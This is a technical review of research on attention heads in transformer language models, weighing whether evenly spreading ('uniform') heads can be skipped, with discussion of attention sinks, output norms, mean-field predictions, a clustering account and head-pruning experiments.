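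Oskin set sinks aside first, defining them broadly as the beginning-of-sequence token, the first 64 positions, newlines, and any token that took more than 5% of a window's weight. Sinks received 60% of all attention weight. The share was 84% at layer 2 and 35–39% at layers 0 and 13. The remaining weight went to these places:

| Where the non-sink weight went | Share |
|---|---|
| The query's own token | 7.2% |
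| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| Repeats of earlier text, sentence starts, numbers, brackets | 11.7% |

About half of the non-sink attention weight fell within 64 tokens. If attention were spread evenly over 2,000 tokens, those 64 would get about 3%, and the previous token would get 0.05% instead of 8.1%.

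These shares limit how many heads can be uniform. Each head's attention weights sum to one per query. About 40% of all weight misses the sinks, and at most 47.5% of that, or 19% of the total, lands more than 64 tokens back. In windows of this length, a uniform head would put roughly three quarters or more of its weight that far back. So on average, no more than about a quarter of Mistral-7B's heads can be uniform at once. The true number is probably much lower, because many non-uniform heads also attend to distant text. Liu and colleagues' two-pass test left out up to 80% of heads. If OPT models resemble Mistral-7B in this respect, most of those heads were not uniform.

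Oskin calls 1,005 of the 1,024 heads "diffuse", meaning that each head's weight is divided among several of the categories. For the median head, the largest category held only 23% of the weight. A diffuse head doesn't necessarily spread its weight evenly for any given query. A head that puts all its weight on the previous token for one query and all of it on a distant name for the next would also count as diffuse.

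The census's 5% rule removes any token that draws a lot of attention, even when that attention may be warranted, so the table understates how concentrated the heads are. All the text was English fiction. The attention shares are pooled over queries, so the shares don't give the entropy of any single row.

### Where the even heads are

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, looked at the attention maps of Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 272 heads, while it answered MMLU questions. They describe four patterns and show one head for each:

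- **First-token sink:** nearly all queries attend to the first token (layer 31, head 1).
- **Diagonal:** each token attends to itself (layer 33, head 7).
- **Uniform:** attention spreads broadly over the text (layer 2, head 6).
- **Random:** attention falls on scattered tokens without an obvious pattern (layer 12, head 7).

They write that a significant majority of heads are sinks or diagonals and that uniform heads occur mostly in the lower layers. They give no numbers for either statement, so both only describe what they saw in the maps. They also suggest that diagonal heads are redundant because these heads bring in nothing from other tokens. Diagonal heads may be redundant, but each one still multiplies the token's vector by its value and output matrices, so it can change the token's state.

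Other evidence places the even heads in the early layers. Chen and colleagues trained a 573-million-parameter model from scratch and tracked the entropy of every head's last row, divided by $\ln N$ so that 1 means perfectly even. Every head in the first layer stayed close to 1 throughout training. In Qwen3-0.6B, the four heads with consistently high entropy were all in the first two layers. *ProxyAttn* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as very dense, meaning its heads spread their weight over many tokens.

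The pattern can change abruptly from one layer to the next. Layer 2 has the largest share of sink weight in Mistral-7B, but Sok and colleagues found their example of a uniform head in layer 2 of Gemma. Chen and colleagues averaged the last-row entropy over the heads of each layer in Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, using 100 examples from each of eleven tasks. In all three models, entropy fell sharply over the first layers, rose and then declined through the middle ones, and rose again near the end before a final drop. The two Qwen models, which have the same number of layers and heads, had very similar maps of entropy by head, but Llama's was different. Uniform heads therefore can't be located by layer number across model families, beyond a rough rule of looking in the first layer or two.

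### Shared tokens, different spread

Wang and colleagues found that heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mostly agree on the important tokens but differ in how many of them they use. They used 8,000-token texts from a test in which the model has to find a planted fact. For each pair of heads in a layer, they took the 1,024 tokens that one head weighted most and added up the other head's weight on them. The totals were very high in every layer they show except the first. A head that spread its weight evenly would put only about an eighth of it on any 1,024 of the 8,000 tokens.

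Wang and colleagues then ranked the tokens by their average weight across all heads and checked how each head's weight was spread along this ranking. All heads gave high weight to the top tokens. Some gave almost none to the rest, while others still gave significant weight to tokens further down. They conclude that heads differ mainly in sparsity, not in which tokens they give the most weight. They use this to speed up long-text processing. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single pooled head estimates which parts of the text are important for all 32 heads in a layer, and each head then gets its own limit on how much of the text to process.

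Sinks explain part of this agreement, since nearly every head gives the first token a large share of its weight. Counting tokens avoids that problem because the sink is then only one entry in thousands. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Less Is More*, using Qwen3-8B on a competition maths problem. At the 20,000th generated token, they marked the 4,000 tokens that each of the 32 heads in layer 4 weighted most. The sets overlapped substantially, and the overlap persisted across layers and generation steps. Part of it came from the most recent tokens, which all heads weighted highly.

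The agreement even extends across models. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared 67 open models from 38 families, with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters, on 850 documents. For each head $h$ and token $s$ they computed a marginal attention:

$$m_s^{(h)} = \lVert v_s W_O^{(h)} \rVert \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\alpha_{t,s}^{(h)}$$

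The first factor is the size of what the head would write if it read only token $s$, so a sink with a tiny value contributes little. The second is the average weight that the document's $n$ tokens give to $s$. Adding the product of the two factors over all heads gives one number per token. On the same document, a model's ranking of the tokens had an average correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other models. The correlation with the consensus on a different document was 0.02, so the ranking comes from the text and not from a general preference for early or late positions.

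If the important tokens are mostly the same across heads, a uniform head and a heavy-hitter head in the same layer may do related jobs, with the uniform head attending further down the same ranking of tokens. Some heads would then be replaceable by others, though this doesn't show which ones. Two heads that attend to the same tokens can still write different things to the residual stream, because each head has its own value and output matrices.

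### No gap between the two types

None of these surveys reports a histogram of entropy for individual heads' last rows with two separate peaks, which would support the two classes that the names "heavy-hitter" and "uniform" suggest. The nearest evidence is Chen and colleagues' search for heads in Qwen3-0.6B that behave the same way on all eleven tasks. Of the model's 448 heads, four always had a normalized entropy above 0.5 and three always had one below 0.06. The other 441 were in between or crossed a threshold from one task to another.

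A head with a normalized entropy of 0.5 also spreads its attention far from evenly. Its effective support is $N^{0.5}$ tokens, which is about 9 for a typical school maths problem of 78 tokens and about 59 for a passage of 3,473 tokens. Chen and colleagues plotted the attention of their high-entropy heads and found that the heads attended selectively to relevant tokens scattered across the text.

Oskin's figures for Mistral-7B suggest a similar gradation in how much weight heads put on sinks. A third of the heads (323) carried half of the non-sink weight, 619 carried 80% and 860 carried 95%. Combined with the overall 40% of weight that missed the sinks, this gives the average for each group:

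| Heads, ranked by non-sink weight | Share of all non-sink weight | Average weight off the sinks, per head |
|---|---|---|
| First 323 | 50% | 64% |
| Next 296 | 30% | 42% |
| Next 241 | 15% | 26% |
| Last 164 | 5% | 13% |

The averages fall steadily, with no obvious break between working and idle heads, though four groups are too few to rule one out. A head can also be idle on some queries and not others. Oskin measured how often each head put at least 90% of its weight on sinks. The median head did so on 3.8% of queries, and a quarter of the heads did so on more than 22.6%.

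Xu and colleagues are the main advocates of sorting heads into two classes. They call a head "rigid" if its entropy stays below $10^{-5}$ nats throughout a text and "dynamic" otherwise, and say that heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separate cleanly. An entropy that low requires one entry to have more than 99.999% of the weight, so the dynamic class includes everything from slightly less concentrated heads to perfectly even ones. The split therefore does little to distinguish heavy-hitter heads from uniform ones. The very low entropies may also be partly due to the method. Xu and colleagues built their coarse matrix from the largest and smallest entries of the queries and keys in each block, which probably gives more extreme scores, and so more concentrated weights, than real pairs of tokens do.

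### Text length and input

The same head can look uniform in a short text and concentrated in a long one. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the nearest dozen tokens would look uniform on Liu and colleagues' eleven-word example, but in a 2,048-token window it would give no weight to more than 99% of the text. This is a realistic case because much of Mistral-7B's non-sink weight goes to nearby tokens.

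Sink counts also depend on text length. Gu and colleagues found that the share of heads with a sink tends to fall as texts get longer, especially with a stricter threshold, and they recommend comparing models only at a fixed length. Sok and colleagues saw sink scores fall with length in their models and attribute this to softmax dividing the same total weight among more tokens. That explanation applies to heads that spread their weight, but a head that gave the first token 90% in every row would keep its score at any length. This fits their results, in which scores above 0.8 fell most slowly.

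These counts also depend on the kind of text. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama-2-7B (layer 16, head 25) that is active on computer code from GitHub but puts its weight on the sink on Wikipedia text. A survey that used only Wikipedia would list this head as a sink and miss its activity on code. They had first seen this switching in a one-layer model trained on artificial sequences. Each token in these sequences is usually drawn with fixed probabilities that depend on the previous token, but after certain trigger tokens the model has to copy the token before the trigger. The trained head attended to that token when it met a trigger, and to the first token otherwise.

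In the extreme case, where the text is one token repeated, the share of heads with a sink falls from over 90% to zero in Mistral-7B and both LLaMA models, as the table of sinks shows. Gu and colleagues prove that in models with these kinds of position encoding, identical opening tokens have identical vectors, so they all have the properties of a sink and split the attention weight. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports a sink score of zero on such sequences in five models. Inserting one different token brought sinks back in 68–80% of heads in Llama-2-7B and 42–55% in Qwen2-7B, but had a weaker effect in Mistral-7B and almost none in Pythia-1B.

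Sok and colleagues, however, observed that heads in Gemma-3-4B tended to keep their pattern when the input changed. All their maps came from MMLU questions, which share a format, and they say the observation needs more rigorous testing. Perhaps most heads are stable and a minority switch, or heads switch only between very different kinds of text.

The strongest evidence of stability comes from Maiorca and colleagues, but it concerns each head's share of a model's total attention rather than how concentrated that attention is. They calculated the shares by adding up each head's marginal attention, which includes a factor for value size, over all tokens. When they grouped heads into ten bands by depth, the profile of shares from one half of their documents correlated at 0.99 with the profile from the other half. Between models of different architectures, the correlation was only 0.37. A head's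 attention weights sum to one for every query, so without the factor for value size every head would have the same share. The profile therefore reflects the size of the values a head tends to read, and a head could keep a constant share while its attention went from concentrated to even.

### Attention weight and usefulness

Oskin also tested whether the heavily weighted positions help predict the next token. For each of the largest categories, Oskin took the 16 heads that carried the most weight in it and turned their attention into a simple rule, such as copying whatever followed the current word at the position the heads attended to. Oskin then measured how much the rule improved a basic word-count predictor's agreement with Mistral-7B's top prediction.

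Distant function words held 17.3% of the non-sink weight, but a rule based on them added at most 0.14 percentage points, less than rules that used no attention. Rules based on the query's own token and the previous token also added almost nothing. The largest gain, about 1.6 points, came from a rule based on 16 of the 1,024 heads. These heads attend to earlier occurrences of the current word, and most are in layers 15 to 22. A survey that ranked categories by total weight would not single them out.

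The other heads score low on this test but may still be useful. Attention to the previous token may supply information that later layers need before they can predict anything, and Oskin suggests that this is the purpose of attending to nearby tokens. Attention to sinks may also be useful. Sok and colleagues found that removing heads with high sink scores usually caused little loss on MMLU, but in the Mistral-7B layers that Oskin tested, spreading a head's sink weight evenly over recent tokens did more harm than zeroing the head.

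## How much a concentrated or an even head adds to the model's state

Liu and colleagues justify skipping even heads because they encode no important interactions between tokens. Oskin's test on Mistral-7B is evidence against that view, because making a head write an even average over tokens hurt the model more than switching the head off. An average that added nothing important should have done no more harm. Attention weights alone can't explain the result, because they give only the proportions in which a head mixes its value vectors. The head's output also depends on how long those vectors are and whether they cancel.

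### Weights and vectors

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) rewrites a head's output so that each token's contribution is visible:

$$a = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the vector the head would add if it put all its weight on token $j$, and $b^V$ is a constant that some models include. The size of a token's contribution is its weight times the length of $f(x_j)$. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. So a plot of attention weights alone, like the one with the fruit-shipping sentence, can't show which head matters.

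To see what evenness does, split each vector into a part that all tokens in the context share and a part specific to the token:

$$f(x_j) = s + u_j$$

The weights sum to one, so the shared part comes through in full:

$$a = \sum_j \alpha_j (s + u_j) = s + \sum_j \alpha_j u_j$$

A head writes $s$ whether its attention is even or concentrated, and the attention pattern affects only the second term. Now suppose that every specific part has length $r$ and that their directions are random and independent. The cross terms then average out to zero, which leaves

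$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a \rVert^2 = \lVert s \rVert^2 + r^2 \sum_j \alpha_j^2$$

The sum of squared weights is 1 when one token has all the weight and $1/n$ when all weights are equal. An even average over $n$ tokens therefore keeps the shared part and shrinks the specific parts from length $r$ to $r/\sqrt{n}$. For the same reason, the error in a poll falls with the square root of the number of people asked.

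This example uses 100 tokens whose vectors have a shared part of length 1 and token-specific parts of length 5. One of the three heads below puts most of its weight on an attention sink, whose vector has length 0.05.

| Attention pattern | Length of output | Shared part's portion of the squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 on every token | 1.12 | 80% |
| 0.9 on one content token, the rest even | 4.61 | 5% |
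| 0.95 on the sink, the rest even | about 0.07 | about half |

The sink head gets 0.0475 from the sink, 0.05 from the shared part of the other tokens, and 0.025 from their specific parts. These combine to about 0.07 if all three are perpendicular, and to 0.10 if the sink's vector points the same way as $s$.

Both concentrated heads count as heavy-hitter heads, but the one off the sink writes about 60 times as much as the one on the sink. The even head writes about 15 times as much as the one on the sink. If the length of a head's output is what matters, dropping heads because they are even would remove the wrong head here.

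The correlation Liu and colleagues claim between even attention and small outputs requires the specific parts to dominate the shared part. If the shared part had length 10 instead of 1, the even head's output would have length 10.0 and that of the head on one content token 11.0, so ranking heads by output norm would hardly separate the two patterns.

### Measures that count cancellation, and measures that don't

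The marginal attention of Maiorca and colleagues multiplies attention weights by vector lengths and adds up the results, which ignores cancellation between vectors. In the example, almost every content token's vector has length 5.1, so the total is 5.1 for both the even head and the head focused on one content token, though the even head's output has length 1.12 and the other's has length 4.61. The measure suits its purpose of ranking tokens, but it would overstate how much an even head adds.

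*Contribution Weights* deals with cancellation by projecting each token's weighted vector onto the head's actual output:

$$c_j = \frac{\alpha_j f(x_j) \cdot a}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

These numbers sum to one, and a token whose vector points against the output gets a negative number. A second version projects the vectors onto the combined output of all heads in the layer, so it also compares heads with one another. If a layer consisted of the three heads in the table and they wrote in perpendicular directions, the head on one content token would supply 94.4% of the layer's output, the even head 5.6% and the sink head 0.02%. If the even head wrote in the same direction as the content-token head, its share would rise to about a fifth.

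Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured the length of a head's output before the output matrix, which can still stretch or shrink it. Even so, this length was a better predictor than attention weights of which heads a model could spare. They note that both very focused and very diffuse attention can look inactive, but they chose not to test a score for diffuse attention because heads in early layers tend to have it and those layers tend to be important.

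### When the shared part is always the same

If the shared part $s$ is the same vector for every text, the head adds a constant, and how much is lost by removing the head depends on the method. In the example, zeroing the even head removes a vector of length 1.12, while replacing its output with the average removes only the leftover specific parts, of length 0.5. For the head on one content token, the two lengths are almost equal, 4.61 and 4.50. Zeroing therefore exaggerates the importance of even heads more than that of concentrated ones.

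This fits the results in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* for the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for school maths. Zeroing them reduced performance on simple arithmetic by 60.2%, and replacing their outputs with the mean reduced it by 55.4%, so what they contribute evidently depends on the input.

A head whose output is constant can still matter to the model. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) credits the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda with the standard example, a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. Zeroing that head could badly damage the model, even though its output carries no information about the input. The paper's own model continues sequences in which each term is a multiple of the last plus a constant. Replacing the first-layer heads' outputs with their averages over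 1,000 samples raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The paper concludes that these heads depend little on their input and are comparatively less useful. The result supports the first conclusion, but the second is shakier, because mean replacement keeps each head's average output and so can't show whether the model needs it.

The size of the constant seems to vary between models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed the units (single numbers in a model's internal vectors) that responded most to grammar, once by setting them to zero and once by replacing them with a mean value. The damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Mistral, Falcon, Phi and DeepSeek models, at 0.766 in Gemma and at 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations were near zero in the models with high correlations, but often not in GPT-2. However,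 the average, as the paper describes it, runs over units as well as sentences, so positive and negative units could cancel, which makes it weak evidence about the constant part of any single head.

Mean replacement also has a practical problem. *Thinking Sparks!* used zeroing because the kinds of mean replacement that were feasible to run often failed to distinguish one group of heads from another.

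### When the shared part changes with the text

The tokens of a text are not independent, and this matters more to an even head than to any other. A report on a football match contains many words about football, and their vectors probably lean the same way. If two tokens' specific parts have an average cosine similarity of $\rho$, the even average of the specific parts has the squared length

$$r^2\Big(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\Big)$$

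With $\rho = 0.05$ and the other numbers as before, the average has length 1.22 instead of 0.5, so it is longer than the constant part. Adding tokens no longer shrinks it toward zero. At 10,000 tokens its length is still 1.12, whereas the average of independent parts would have length 0.05.

An even head averages over all the tokens in a text, so its output keeps what they have in common, such as topic, language or style. Replacing that output with its mean over many texts would remove this information, since the mean contains no particular topic. In the first layer, where a token's vector does not yet include information from its neighbours, the even average is close to a count of which words the text contains. In later layers it can also carry information that earlier heads added about those words. So even if Liu and colleagues are right that an even head encodes no relation between two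 particular tokens, its output can still depend on the input in a useful way.

### What average attention can and can't supply

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how much of a head's behaviour one can predict without knowing word order. They ran about two million tokens of web text through each model. For each head, they recorded the average weight that one kind of token (such as "was") gives another (such as "October") when both are present, and the average vector that each kind supplies. To predict the head's output on a new text, they looked up the averages for the tokens present, rescaled the weights to sum to one, and added up the weighted vectors. They call this prediction the head's mean field. A strictly even head is a special case in which a kind of token draws attention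 only in proportion to how often it occurs.

All heads start out spreading their weight almost evenly. In Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints, a head's average weight varied between kinds of token by a factor of only about 1.5 at the start of training and more than 20 by the end. But in the models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, some heads barely moved from their near-uniform start. This suggests that some even heads in trained models never specialised. The measure compares averages, though, so a head that concentrates on a different, unpredictable kind of token each time could also look near-uniform.

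Adler and colleagues then replaced the output of every head with its mean field whenever the current token was one of the 1,000 most common types, which make up about 65% of text. Up to roughly training step 100, this changed the loss by no more than a few thousandths of a nat, although training had already lowered the loss by more than three nats. The models had therefore learned a good deal in their value matrices, feed-forward networks and embeddings while their attention was still nearly even. The experiment can't show how much the even averages contributed, because it replaced attention instead of removing it.

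The replacement became expensive once the heads began to attend selectively. After about 100 billion tokens of training, it cost 2.5 to 2.8 nats in two Pythia models and in OLMo-2-7B, which multiplies perplexity by 12 to 17. The cost also depended heavily on the prompt:

| Loss added by the mean field, in nats | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequence of random tokens | 9.19 | 14.01 |
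| Five worked examples, then a new question | 9.90 | 18.02 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Random tokens, nothing to predict from | −0.82 | 2.00 |

The repeated sequences and worked examples require the model to find a pattern in the prompt, and an average that ignores order can't supply it. This supports the narrow part of Liu and colleagues' intuition. A strictly even head is a cruder average than the mean field, so it can't find the pattern on its own.

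In a separate test of how much the learned preferences matter, Adler and colleagues used the average weights to predict the average vector for each kind of token at each layer, then measured the prediction's cosine similarity to the real vector. The similarity was 0.907 for GPT-2 and 0.830 for Gemma-2-2B. When they kept each head's total weight on these tokens but spread it evenly over all 1,000 kinds, the similarity fell to 0.776 and 0.666, slightly below the 0.797 and 0.686 they got by running each token through the model without context. In Qwen-3-14B, the even spread lowered the similarity from 0.816 to 0.061, and holding a few outlier dimensions of the vectors at their usual values raised it only to 0.089.

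Even mixing did no better than no mixing in this test, which shows that a model can't get by with only even heads. It doesn't show that natural even heads are useless, because the test made every head in the model even at once. The test also spread weight over kinds of token that might not appear in the text, whereas a natural even head averages over the tokens actually present.

#### Individual heads

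In the study's survey of GPT-2's 144 heads, head 10 in layer 1 (counting from zero) comes closest to a working even head, because it attends widely across the context. For a given kind of token, 90–99% of the variation in its output lies in the directions that GPT-2 uses to encode position. Adler and colleagues found that it carries the absolute positions of the tokens it attends to. An even average of those positions would fall roughly in the middle of the text read so far, so later layers could use the output to estimate how far along the current token is. The square-root shrinkage does not apply, because the vectors for neighbouring positions are related and do not cancel. The head ranked seventh of the 144 for how far its behaviour departed from its mean field.

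This result comes from one head in one small model, GPT-2, which adds a learned position vector to each token at the start. Llama, Mistral and many other recent models instead encode position by rotating queries and keys. Their value vectors don't carry position in this way, so an even head in those models would have to serve some other function.

The survey's topic head, head 8 in layer 9, does not spread its attention evenly, though topic is the obvious kind of information for an even head to carry. Adler and colleagues took the eight places where the head's output departed most from its mean field and translated the difference into words. For a passage about a presidential inauguration, the top words were "Trump", "Ivanka" and "Melania", and in all eight cases the words matched the document's topic. In each case, however, one token had between 51% and 86% of the weight. In three cases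 it was the beginning-of-text token, which comes before everything else and so can't contain information about the topic. The topic in those three cases must have come from the remaining 42–49% of the weight. A head can therefore deliver specific information even when more than half of its weight is on a sink token.

Heads with predictable outputs can also matter. Four of the six GPT-2 heads that best match their mean fields are among the eight whose removal most harms the layer-by-layer prediction of average vectors. This is harm to Adler and colleagues' simplified model of GPT-2, not to GPT-2's own predictions. The four heads are in the first layer, and several attend to copies of the current token, so their attention is not even. A head whose output can be predicted from the tokens present still writes different vectors for different tokens, and replacing its output with a single average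 would lose those differences.

### Why spreading out the sink's share did harm

Splitting token vectors into shared and specific parts helps explain Oskin's result. Every content token's vector includes the shared part $s$, so a head can avoid adding $s$ to the model's state only by putting its attention weight on a token whose vector lacks it, such as an attention sink.

Oskin spread the weight that a head had placed on sinks uniformly over the last 64 tokens. This did more harm than zeroing the head in both of the layers tested, 0 and 8. If a head has 60% of its weight on sinks, the average for Mistral-7B, and the vectors have the same lengths as in the worked example, the sink weight adds about 0.03 before spreading. After spreading, it adds 0.6 of the shared part and 0.375 of specific parts, a combined length of 0.71. Zeroing the head would remove its useful 40% and add nothing. Since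 spreading did more harm even though it kept that 40%, the unwanted average must have harmed the model's predictions more than the useful 40% helped them.

Oskin calls such an average noise, and in Li and Janson's terms it would count as spoofing. The test therefore shows that averaging tokens evenly can be harmful, even though the result is bland. It doesn't show that heads that naturally attend evenly are useful, because training had shaped these heads' value matrices for a different attention pattern, and later layers had never received the resulting output.

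But the test raises the question of why natural even heads don't use a sink. A trained head with nothing useful to contribute can put its weight on a sink and add little to the state. An even head may spread its weight because the average is useful, or because no good sink is available. The second explanation is more plausible in the first layers, where sinks are weakest in several models and where most of the even heads seem to be.

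### Attention as clustering

Liu and colleagues offer a theory of why only some heads matter for a given token. They suggest that an attention head performs mean-shift clustering. Mean shift finds groups in data by repeatedly moving each point to a weighted average of the points around it, with similar points counting for more, until the points stop moving. Points that end up together form a cluster.

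The resemblance to attention is easy to see. Let $y$ be the current token's vector and $x_j$ the vectors of the tokens in the context. Define

$$K(x_j, y) = e^{\,y W^Q (W^K)^\top x_j}, \qquad m(y) = \frac{\sum_j K(x_j,y)\,x_j}{\sum_j K(x_j,y)}$$

Then $m(y)$ is an average of the context weighted by similarity, and the head's output is $m(y)W^V$. Liu and colleagues next set $W^V$ to the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and include the residual connection and the normalisation that follows. The token's new vector is

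$$\hat{y} = \text{Normalize}\big(y + m(y)\big)$$

This stops changing when $y$ points in the same direction as $m(y)$, whereas mean shift stops when the two are equal. On this account, each head pulls a token towards tokens already near it in the space defined by that head's query and key matrices. After several layers, tokens form clusters, with high attention inside a cluster and low attention outside it. Different heads form different clusters, so for a given token some heads find close neighbours and others don't.

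#### The simplifications

Setting $W^V$ to the identity is the most consequential simplification. It can't hold literally, because each head in OPT-175B reduces a vector of 12,288 numbers to 128, so its output is confined to about 1% of the available dimensions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the value part has to differ if a model is to encode more complicated concepts.

Ignoring the value matrix or treating it as the identity is a common simplification. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026), which builds on the same account to choose which tokens to read, sets the matrix aside "for a moment". *Attention-based clustering* (2025) adopts identity values as a convention and studies a two-head predictor on artificial data drawn from two clusters. The simplification is reasonable for studying which tokens attract attention, because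 a layer's attention weights don't depend on its values.

Assuming identity values removes the differences between heads that matter for deciding which ones a model can skip. Under this assumption, every even head in a layer writes the same vector, the plain average of the context, so one could replace all the others with some rescaling. Real heads have their own value and output matrices, so two even heads can extract different things from the same average.

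The account also treats attention as one repeated operation, as in mean shift, but each layer of a transformer has new matrices, dozens of heads acting at once, and a feed-forward network before the next step. A mean-shift kernel also gives the most weight to the nearest points, whereas a head's query and key matrices can differ, so it can give the most weight to tokens quite unlike the current one, such as whichever token came just before it.

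#### The toy example

Liu and colleagues' appendix asks why clusters should form during training and works through a case with two vectors, $x$ and $y$, each of length 1. Attention from $x$ produces

$$z = (1-p)\,x + p\,y, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,1 - x \cdot y}}$$

They assume a loss that falls as $z$ gets longer, and show that training then pulls $x$ and $y$ together if $1 - x \cdot y < 1.5424$, which means $x \cdot y > -0.54$ (the paper prints −0.4576, apparently a slip). Since $x \cdot y$ lies between −1 and 1, most pairs meet this condition.

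The choice of loss nearly guarantees this result. The average of two vectors of length 1 is longest when they point the same way, so a loss that rewards length will tend to align them. A language model's loss rewards predicting the next token, and the example doesn't connect the two losses. The example also has only one head, so it provides no comparison between an even head and a concentrated one.

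#### What the account implies for an even head

Taken at face value, the clustering account implies that an even head pulls the current token towards the centre of the text, because $m(y)$ is the average of the whole context when all the similarities are equal. In mean-shift terms, this is a step with a very wide kernel, which treats the entire context as one cluster. The pull would contain the shared part and the text's common theme, which have a length of about 1.1 to 1.6 in the worked example.

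The derivation gives no reason to think this step is less important than a step towards a nearby cluster. Liu and colleagues prove bounds on how much a layer's attention adds to a token's vector, but the bounds cover the whole block of heads and don't divide the total among them. The account describes where tokens move but has no term for the next-token prediction, so it can't determine which movements the prediction needs.

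## Experiments that remove heads chosen by a score

The most direct way to test whether a model needs its even heads is to remove them and measure how its predictions change. Researchers have removed heads from trained transformers since 2019, but they have nearly always chosen which heads to remove by criteria other than evenness.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed heads in a translation model and in BERT, which they used to classify sentence pairs. When they removed one head at a time from the translation model's encoder, only 8 of 96 removals changed the translation score by a statistically significant amount, and four of those improved it. They then ranked all the heads in each model by a gradient score similar to the one in *ShadowLLM* and removed them 10% at a time. Performance did not drop noticeably until 20% of the heads were gone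 from the translation model and 40% from BERT, after which it fell sharply.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, called a head "confident" if its largest attention weight was high on average, and estimated each head's importance by tracing a translation model's top prediction back through the network. The two measures agreed reasonably well, which fits the idea that heads with concentrated attention contribute most to predictions. The clear exception was in the first layer, where the most important head attended mostly to rare words and had a low average maximum weight. Pruning unconfident heads would therefore have removed the most important head in that layer.

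Voita and colleagues then attached a gate to each of the 48 heads that read the source sentence and trained the model with a penalty for every open gate. With 38 heads gone, the model lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a translation score that runs from 0 to 100. But that part of the model kept training while the heads disappeared, so the surviving heads could take over some of the work. The result shows how few heads a model can learn to work with, but not how many could be removed from a finished model without further training. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues studied removing heads from a finished large language model, OPT-66B, which Liu and colleagues also used a year later.

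### Twelve scores for an inactive head

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran the most systematic test on finished models. They wrote down six ways in which a head could be inactive on a given text:

| Score | A head looks inactive if |
|---|---|
| Average weight of first token | the first token gets a lot of its attention |
| Average entropy | its attention rows are concentrated |
| First-token value norm | the first token's value vector is short |
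| Average value norm | value vectors are short in general |
| Last-token output norm | its output at the last token is short |
| Average output norm | its outputs are short across the text |

Each score also has a version divided by the average for the heads in the same layer, making twelve scores in total. For every input, they scored all the heads, zeroed those past a threshold throughout the text, and recorded the model's accuracy on MMLU. They tested 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. Each score had seven thresholds, set to remove between 0 and about 30% of heads. As a control, they zeroed heads at random.

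This table gives the largest share of heads that they could remove while accuracy stayed within 1% of the full model's:

| Model | Heads with most weight on the first token | Heads picked by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
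| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

Average output norm relative to the layer was the best score overall, ranking first for 8 of the 14 models and in the top three for 13. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, for example, a head counted as inactive if its average output norm was below 0.457 times its layer's average, which flagged 15% of heads on MMLU. Low entropy was not the best score for any model on MMLU, PIQA or WinoGrande.

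The 12.2% is somewhat optimistic because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the thresholds using MMLU questions and then picked the best of eleven scores for each model by its result on MMLU. With the relative output norm alone, which they report for three models, the average is 8.6%. But the figure also depends on the test, since the same procedure allowed them to remove 21.4% of heads on PIQA and 14.5% on WinoGrande.

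These shares are far below the half that Liu and colleagues skipped in OPT-175B, although both studies used output norm. Part of the gap must come from the tests, since the older OPT models had little accuracy to lose. The studies also differ in that Liu and colleagues dropped a head's contribution only at the current token, whereas Sandoval-Segura and colleagues dropped it at every position in the text.

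The scores also flagged mostly different heads, so most heads with short outputs are not the ones with the strongest first-token sinks. When each score flagged about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 19% of the heads flagged by any output or value score were also first-token heads, compared with 10% expected by chance. Multiplying each output by the head's output matrix before measuring its length only changed the average over three models from 8.6% to 8.3%.

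### The missing test for even heads

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used an entropy score to remove heads whose entropy was below a threshold. They could have tested the claim about uniform heads by removing those above the threshold instead, but they left this out because uniform heads tend to be in the early layers, which tend to be important.

That reason implies that Liu and colleagues are wrong, because a model can't skip heads with even attention if their place in the model makes removing them harmful. But this is only a prediction, and a layer can be important without each of its heads being important. Dividing by layer averages would also have dealt with much of the worry, since it would have flagged heads that are even relative to their own layer.

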